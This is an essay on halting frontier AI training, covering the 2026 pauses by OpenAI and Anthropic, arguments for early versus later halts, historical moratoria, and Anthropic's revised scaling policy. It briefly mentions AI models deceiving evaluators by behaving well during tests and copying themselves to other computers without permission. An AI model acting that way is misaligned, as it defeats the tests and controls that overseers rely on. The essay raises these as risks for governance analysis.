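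But alarm clearly affected when the halts happened. Most followed an incident or a discovery about what a model could do, and seven of the eight were in 2026. Companies stopped training for at least a few days despite strong reasons to continue. If alarm had played no part, they would have repaired the weaknesses while training continued.

Alarm has not yet made halts to training much longer. OpenAI's September pause was shorter than its August one, although concern had grown in between, and even Anthropic's delay is planned to last only weeks. Every training halt that has ended did so when the company that ordered it decided to continue. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", but the pause lasted 11 days, which is too short to show whether investors or customers would have forced the company to resume.

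A more expensive halt would be a better test. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines Anthropic discovering that its safety case has failed while it is two months ahead of its rivals. Its policy requires it to delay development until it has contained the risk or used up its lead. The company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value each day, or $120 billion over 60 days, which is about 8 per cent of its value at the offering. The author expects enormous pressure to fix the problem quickly, and thinks Anthropic would probably try the cheapest remedies before it stopped training.

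Such a company could lose its lead before the danger had passed. The closest real example may come in January, if Anthropic's security and alignment work is unfinished and OpenAI is still training.

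## Can early action keep a late halt possible?

Some people want to stop AI eventually but would rather wait until the danger is clearer. In mid-2026 the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that they should try to pause soon, and Dickens extended her argument.

She thinks a halt would take too long to arrange at the last moment, and that AI would keep improving in the meantime. One of her supporters expects the first round of international talks to fail and the eventual agreement to take effect two years after governments sign it.

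Grace also expects a first halt to make a second much more likely. It would leave behind inspectors, legal definitions and experienced officials. Many people withhold support for a halt because they think it is impossible, and one example would prove them wrong. It might also encourage members of the public who dislike AI but feel powerless to affect it.

Grace's opponents often say that today's models are not dangerous yet. She replies that some already seem somewhat dangerous and that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest are. She thinks it will be very late to begin by the time people are sure.

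### Reasons to save a halt for later

One reason to wait is that better models could do more safety research during the halt. A critic of early pauses guesses that a halt might be ten times as useful once AI can help substantially with the problems the halt is meant to solve. On that estimate, a six-month halt later would be as useful as a five-year halt now.

But AI may not help equally with everything. Developers can train a model to write code because a computer can check the result, whereas nobody can quickly check a philosophical argument or a 20-year strategy. Models might therefore become good at building AI long before they are good at deciding what to do about it. METR found that models did much worse on work requiring judgement, which supports this concern.

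Another reason to wait is that willingness to pause may be limited. If the world will tolerate only a few months without progress, it should save them for the most dangerous moment. Grace thinks willingness might grow with practice instead. The halts of 2026 are weak evidence for her view. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in the summer and again in the autumn, but all of those halts were short.

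A company or country that stops alone can do so only for as long as its lead over rivals lasts. A company that is six months ahead and pauses for two has four months left to use for safety later. This is a good reason not to waste a lead, but a lead can't always be saved. Rivals may catch up anyway by copying the leader's methods or buying more chips, and then the company will have gained no safety from its lead. This objection to pausing early also has little force against a halt that includes all the serious competitors, which is the kind most campaigners want.

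Other critics doubt that a halt needs much preparation. The US government's order against Fable 5 took effect within a day. One critic thinks the government could likewise tell the few largest laboratories to stop development, get perhaps 80 per cent of the benefit, and work out the details later. That may work for American companies, but the US government cannot give orders to Chinese ones. The plan also depends on an alarming event coming early enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that one will.

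### Would a needless halt discredit the next one?

If governments stopped AI and nothing bad happened, people might conclude that the warnings had been false, because they could not see any disaster the halt had prevented. Companies would point to the money they had lost, and a Chinese company might have caught up. One critic of Grace's argument puts the chance that an early halt would help a later one at about 50 per cent.

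Whether that is good enough depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a late halt has a 20 per cent chance of happening if nobody attempts an early one. An early halt that people judge a success raises that chance to 35 per cent, and one they judge a failure lowers it to 10 per cent. Attempting an early halt then improves the odds of a late one if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being judged a success. If the penalty for failure were large enough, even a 50 per cent chance would be too low.

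The critics' main example is the covid pandemic. They suspect that people would be less willing to accept measures like the school and shop closures of 2020 again. The evidence partly supports them. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023, and then recovered slightly. Kaiser Health News reported that by September 2021 more than half of US states had passed laws limiting health officials' emergency powers. Grace would expect a first attempt to leave such powers in place for later use, but those states weakened them.

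But most people did not turn against the restrictions. In a later Pew survey, about six in ten Americans thought their area had had the right number of restrictions or too few, while almost four in ten thought it should have had fewer. In Britain, YouGov found 93 per cent support for the first lockdown in March 2020. More than three-quarters of people in England still supported the third in January 2021, when hospitals were filling up again. People seem to judge a repeated measure largely by the danger they face at the time.

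South Korea's experience supports Grace more directly. Its response to one outbreak helped with the next because officials corrected what had gone wrong. In 2015 MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there, and the public blamed the government for responding slowly. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests in an emergency, and in February 2020 it approved a covid test within weeks of the country's first case.

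Lockdowns also affected almost everyone, but most people would barely notice a halt to training at first. A backlash against a halt would therefore probably begin with companies and investors. They might not need to turn the public against halts if they could persuade legislators to remove the power to order one, as the states did with health officials.

### Would a temporary halt become permanent?

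Some opponents of a pause worry instead that governments would never lift it. One of them argued in 2023 that there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. As evidence, he cited some moratoria that had lapsed and others that had become lasting bans.

| Moratorium | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Most resumed in 1975 |
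| US funding for research that makes some viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 and imposed another in 2025 |
| Some consumer genetic tests in the United States, 2013 | Regulators began allowing them again in 2015 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a partial ban followed in 1963 |
| Human cloning and inherited gene editing | Many countries still ban them |
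| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | A three-month suspension led to a complete exit |

Nuclear testing is a poor example of a temporary halt becoming permanent. The 1958 moratorium collapsed after almost three years, and the Soviet Union then set off the largest bomb in history. The 1963 treaty was a new agreement, which the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about. Germany's suspension did become permanent, but it restored an older plan to give up nuclear power.

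The virus research pause is more encouraging for Grace, because the US government lifted it and later stopped funding such research again. But suspicion that covid had come from a laboratory probably contributed more to the second stop than experience with the first did.

Bans on human cloning have lasted partly because few people want to do it. But thousands of investors and engineers would want AI development to resume, so a halt to AI seems more likely to end too early than never to end. It might never end, though, if companies first had to prove that a new model was safe, because a deceptive model could behave well during every test. A regulator might also be reluctant to lift the halt, because it would be blamed for any accident that followed but would get little blame for benefits people missed during the halt.

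A halt would become harder to enforce over time if research on chips and training methods continued. Suppose the price of computing halves every two and a half years and the amount needed to train a given model halves every nine months, roughly the rates used in the 2023 argument. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $2.5 million in five years, so inspectors could no longer rely on finding a few enormous data centres. On that argument, a very long halt would need worldwide surveillance, and perhaps a world government.

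One reply is that most governments would rather give up the halt than accept a police state. A halt could also cover chip production and some research, as the plan for inference-only chips partly does, so that costs fell more slowly. A permanent halt therefore seems possible but unlikely. Governments could reduce the risk further by making a halt expire after, say, two years unless they voted to renew it, but opponents would then know how long they had to wait.

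### Preparing without stopping

People who disagree about pausing now can still agree to prepare for a later halt. In the small model of the cost of a halt and the will to impose it, a disaster in year 5 raised the will to 34, short of the cost of 35. If preparation had reduced the cost by 5, the same disaster would have made a halt feasible for about ten weeks.

Ten weeks is not long enough to develop a policy, so somebody would need to have drafted the law already. It would have to define frontier training, name the agency in charge, and set the conditions for resuming it. This is how advocates prepare for what Kingdon calls a policy window. A finished bill might have given Congress a way to act on the alarm over the Hugging Face attack.

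Drafting takes little effort, but a draft can become outdated. A computing limit written in 2026 might not cover a dangerous model in 2029 that needed far less computing power to train.

Verification takes longer to prepare and is harder to improvise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has a team working on ways to implement a halt, including how to keep track of chips. The United States and China could practise inspecting a few data centres without stopping any training. If their inspectors learned to detect a large training run, neither country would have to rely on trusting the other to stop.

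A government that prepares for a halt can point to a draft treaty as evidence of action while companies go on as before. Preparation is therefore a poor substitute for a halt if Grace is right about the danger, though it is still useful if she has the timing wrong.

### Why a trigger might hold

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that requires a halt after a particular finding. For example, Congress could pass a law in 2027 requiring companies to stop training any model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. If a model showed this ability in 2029, the law would require a halt without a new vote. Opponents would have to repeal the law to prevent the halt, which would be hard for the same reasons that it is hard to pass any bill in Congress.

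The trigger does not make a halt less disruptive. By 2029, many more people might depend on AI than when Congress passed the law, so opponents would have a stronger reason to seek its repeal. A company's own pledge is even weaker, because the company can change it without asking a legislature.

Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

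### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a policy that distinguishes what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

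Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years.

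The pledge also gave the people who assessed the models a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because Anthropic might have to stop if it had. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he does not think they made unreasonable decisions. A pledge to stop at a threshold can therefore bias the assessment of whether a model has crossed it.

Karnofsky adds that evidence may stay ambiguous for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make certain weapons. More than nine months later, despite an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped alone in such a "grey zone" would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

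These are good arguments against a company stopping alone, but they are weaker against a law that applies to every company, since no American rival could then take advantage. Karnofsky himself thinks companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. However, a regulator would also have trouble with ambiguous test results, and with pressure on the testers if they worked for the companies.

Karnofsky says the policy always allowed for revision, and that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. One critic replies that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic had also warned that the required protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders now treat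 all such promises by AI companies as worthless. A broken pledge can make the next one less useful, even if the company had good reasons for breaking it.

### What remains of the trigger

Anthropic still promises to delay development of a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the promise applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make such a case. If several companies are close together and one is careless, Anthropic may continue development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams often take the greatest risks in close races.

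In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. In July it changed its definition of the threshold for automated research, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The February version set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the July version, steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

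Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is less alarming than an accelerating one. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a definition is better or just more convenient, especially when the company that writes it would face the consequences of crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November was its own choice and did not come from a trigger. This gives Karnofsky some support, because a company with more discretion did wait, but Anthropic can use the same discretion to resume.

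Karnofsky thinks such policies work best when their targets are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate to stop users from bypassing the safeguards on dangerous topics. A trigger might likewise last longer if it first required steps that companies could take, such as giving inspectors access, and required a halt only at a higher threshold. It would also help if someone other than the developer decided whether a model had crossed that threshold.

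### What each measure changes

| Measure | Effect on the cost of a late halt | Effect on support for one |
|---|---|---|
| An early halt to training | Lowers it if dependence grows more slowly, but raises it if rivals who did not stop catch up | Raises it if people think the halt worked, lowers it if they think it was needless |
| A drafted law or treaty | Lowers it a little, by planning for compensation and exceptions | Raises it little in advance, but lets officials use alarm before it fades |
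| Verification | Lowers the risk of losing to a cheat | Raises it among people who oppose stopping alone |
| A company's own trigger | Hardly changes it | May lower it if the company breaks its word |
| A trigger in law | Lowers it if investors believe the law and build less | Makes a halt less dependent on support at the time |
| Trained staff and older systems kept as a fallback | Lowers the cost of halting use, but hardly affects training | Raises it among people who would otherwise lose a service |

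A law that triggers a halt in training could affect what the halt would cost long before it took place. If lenders thought the government would really stop training at a certain threshold, they would hesitate to finance data centres that were worth building only if training continued past it. Fewer people would then have money at stake when a model reached the threshold. But if lenders expected Congress to repeal the law under pressure, they would lend anyway, and their loans would add to that pressure.
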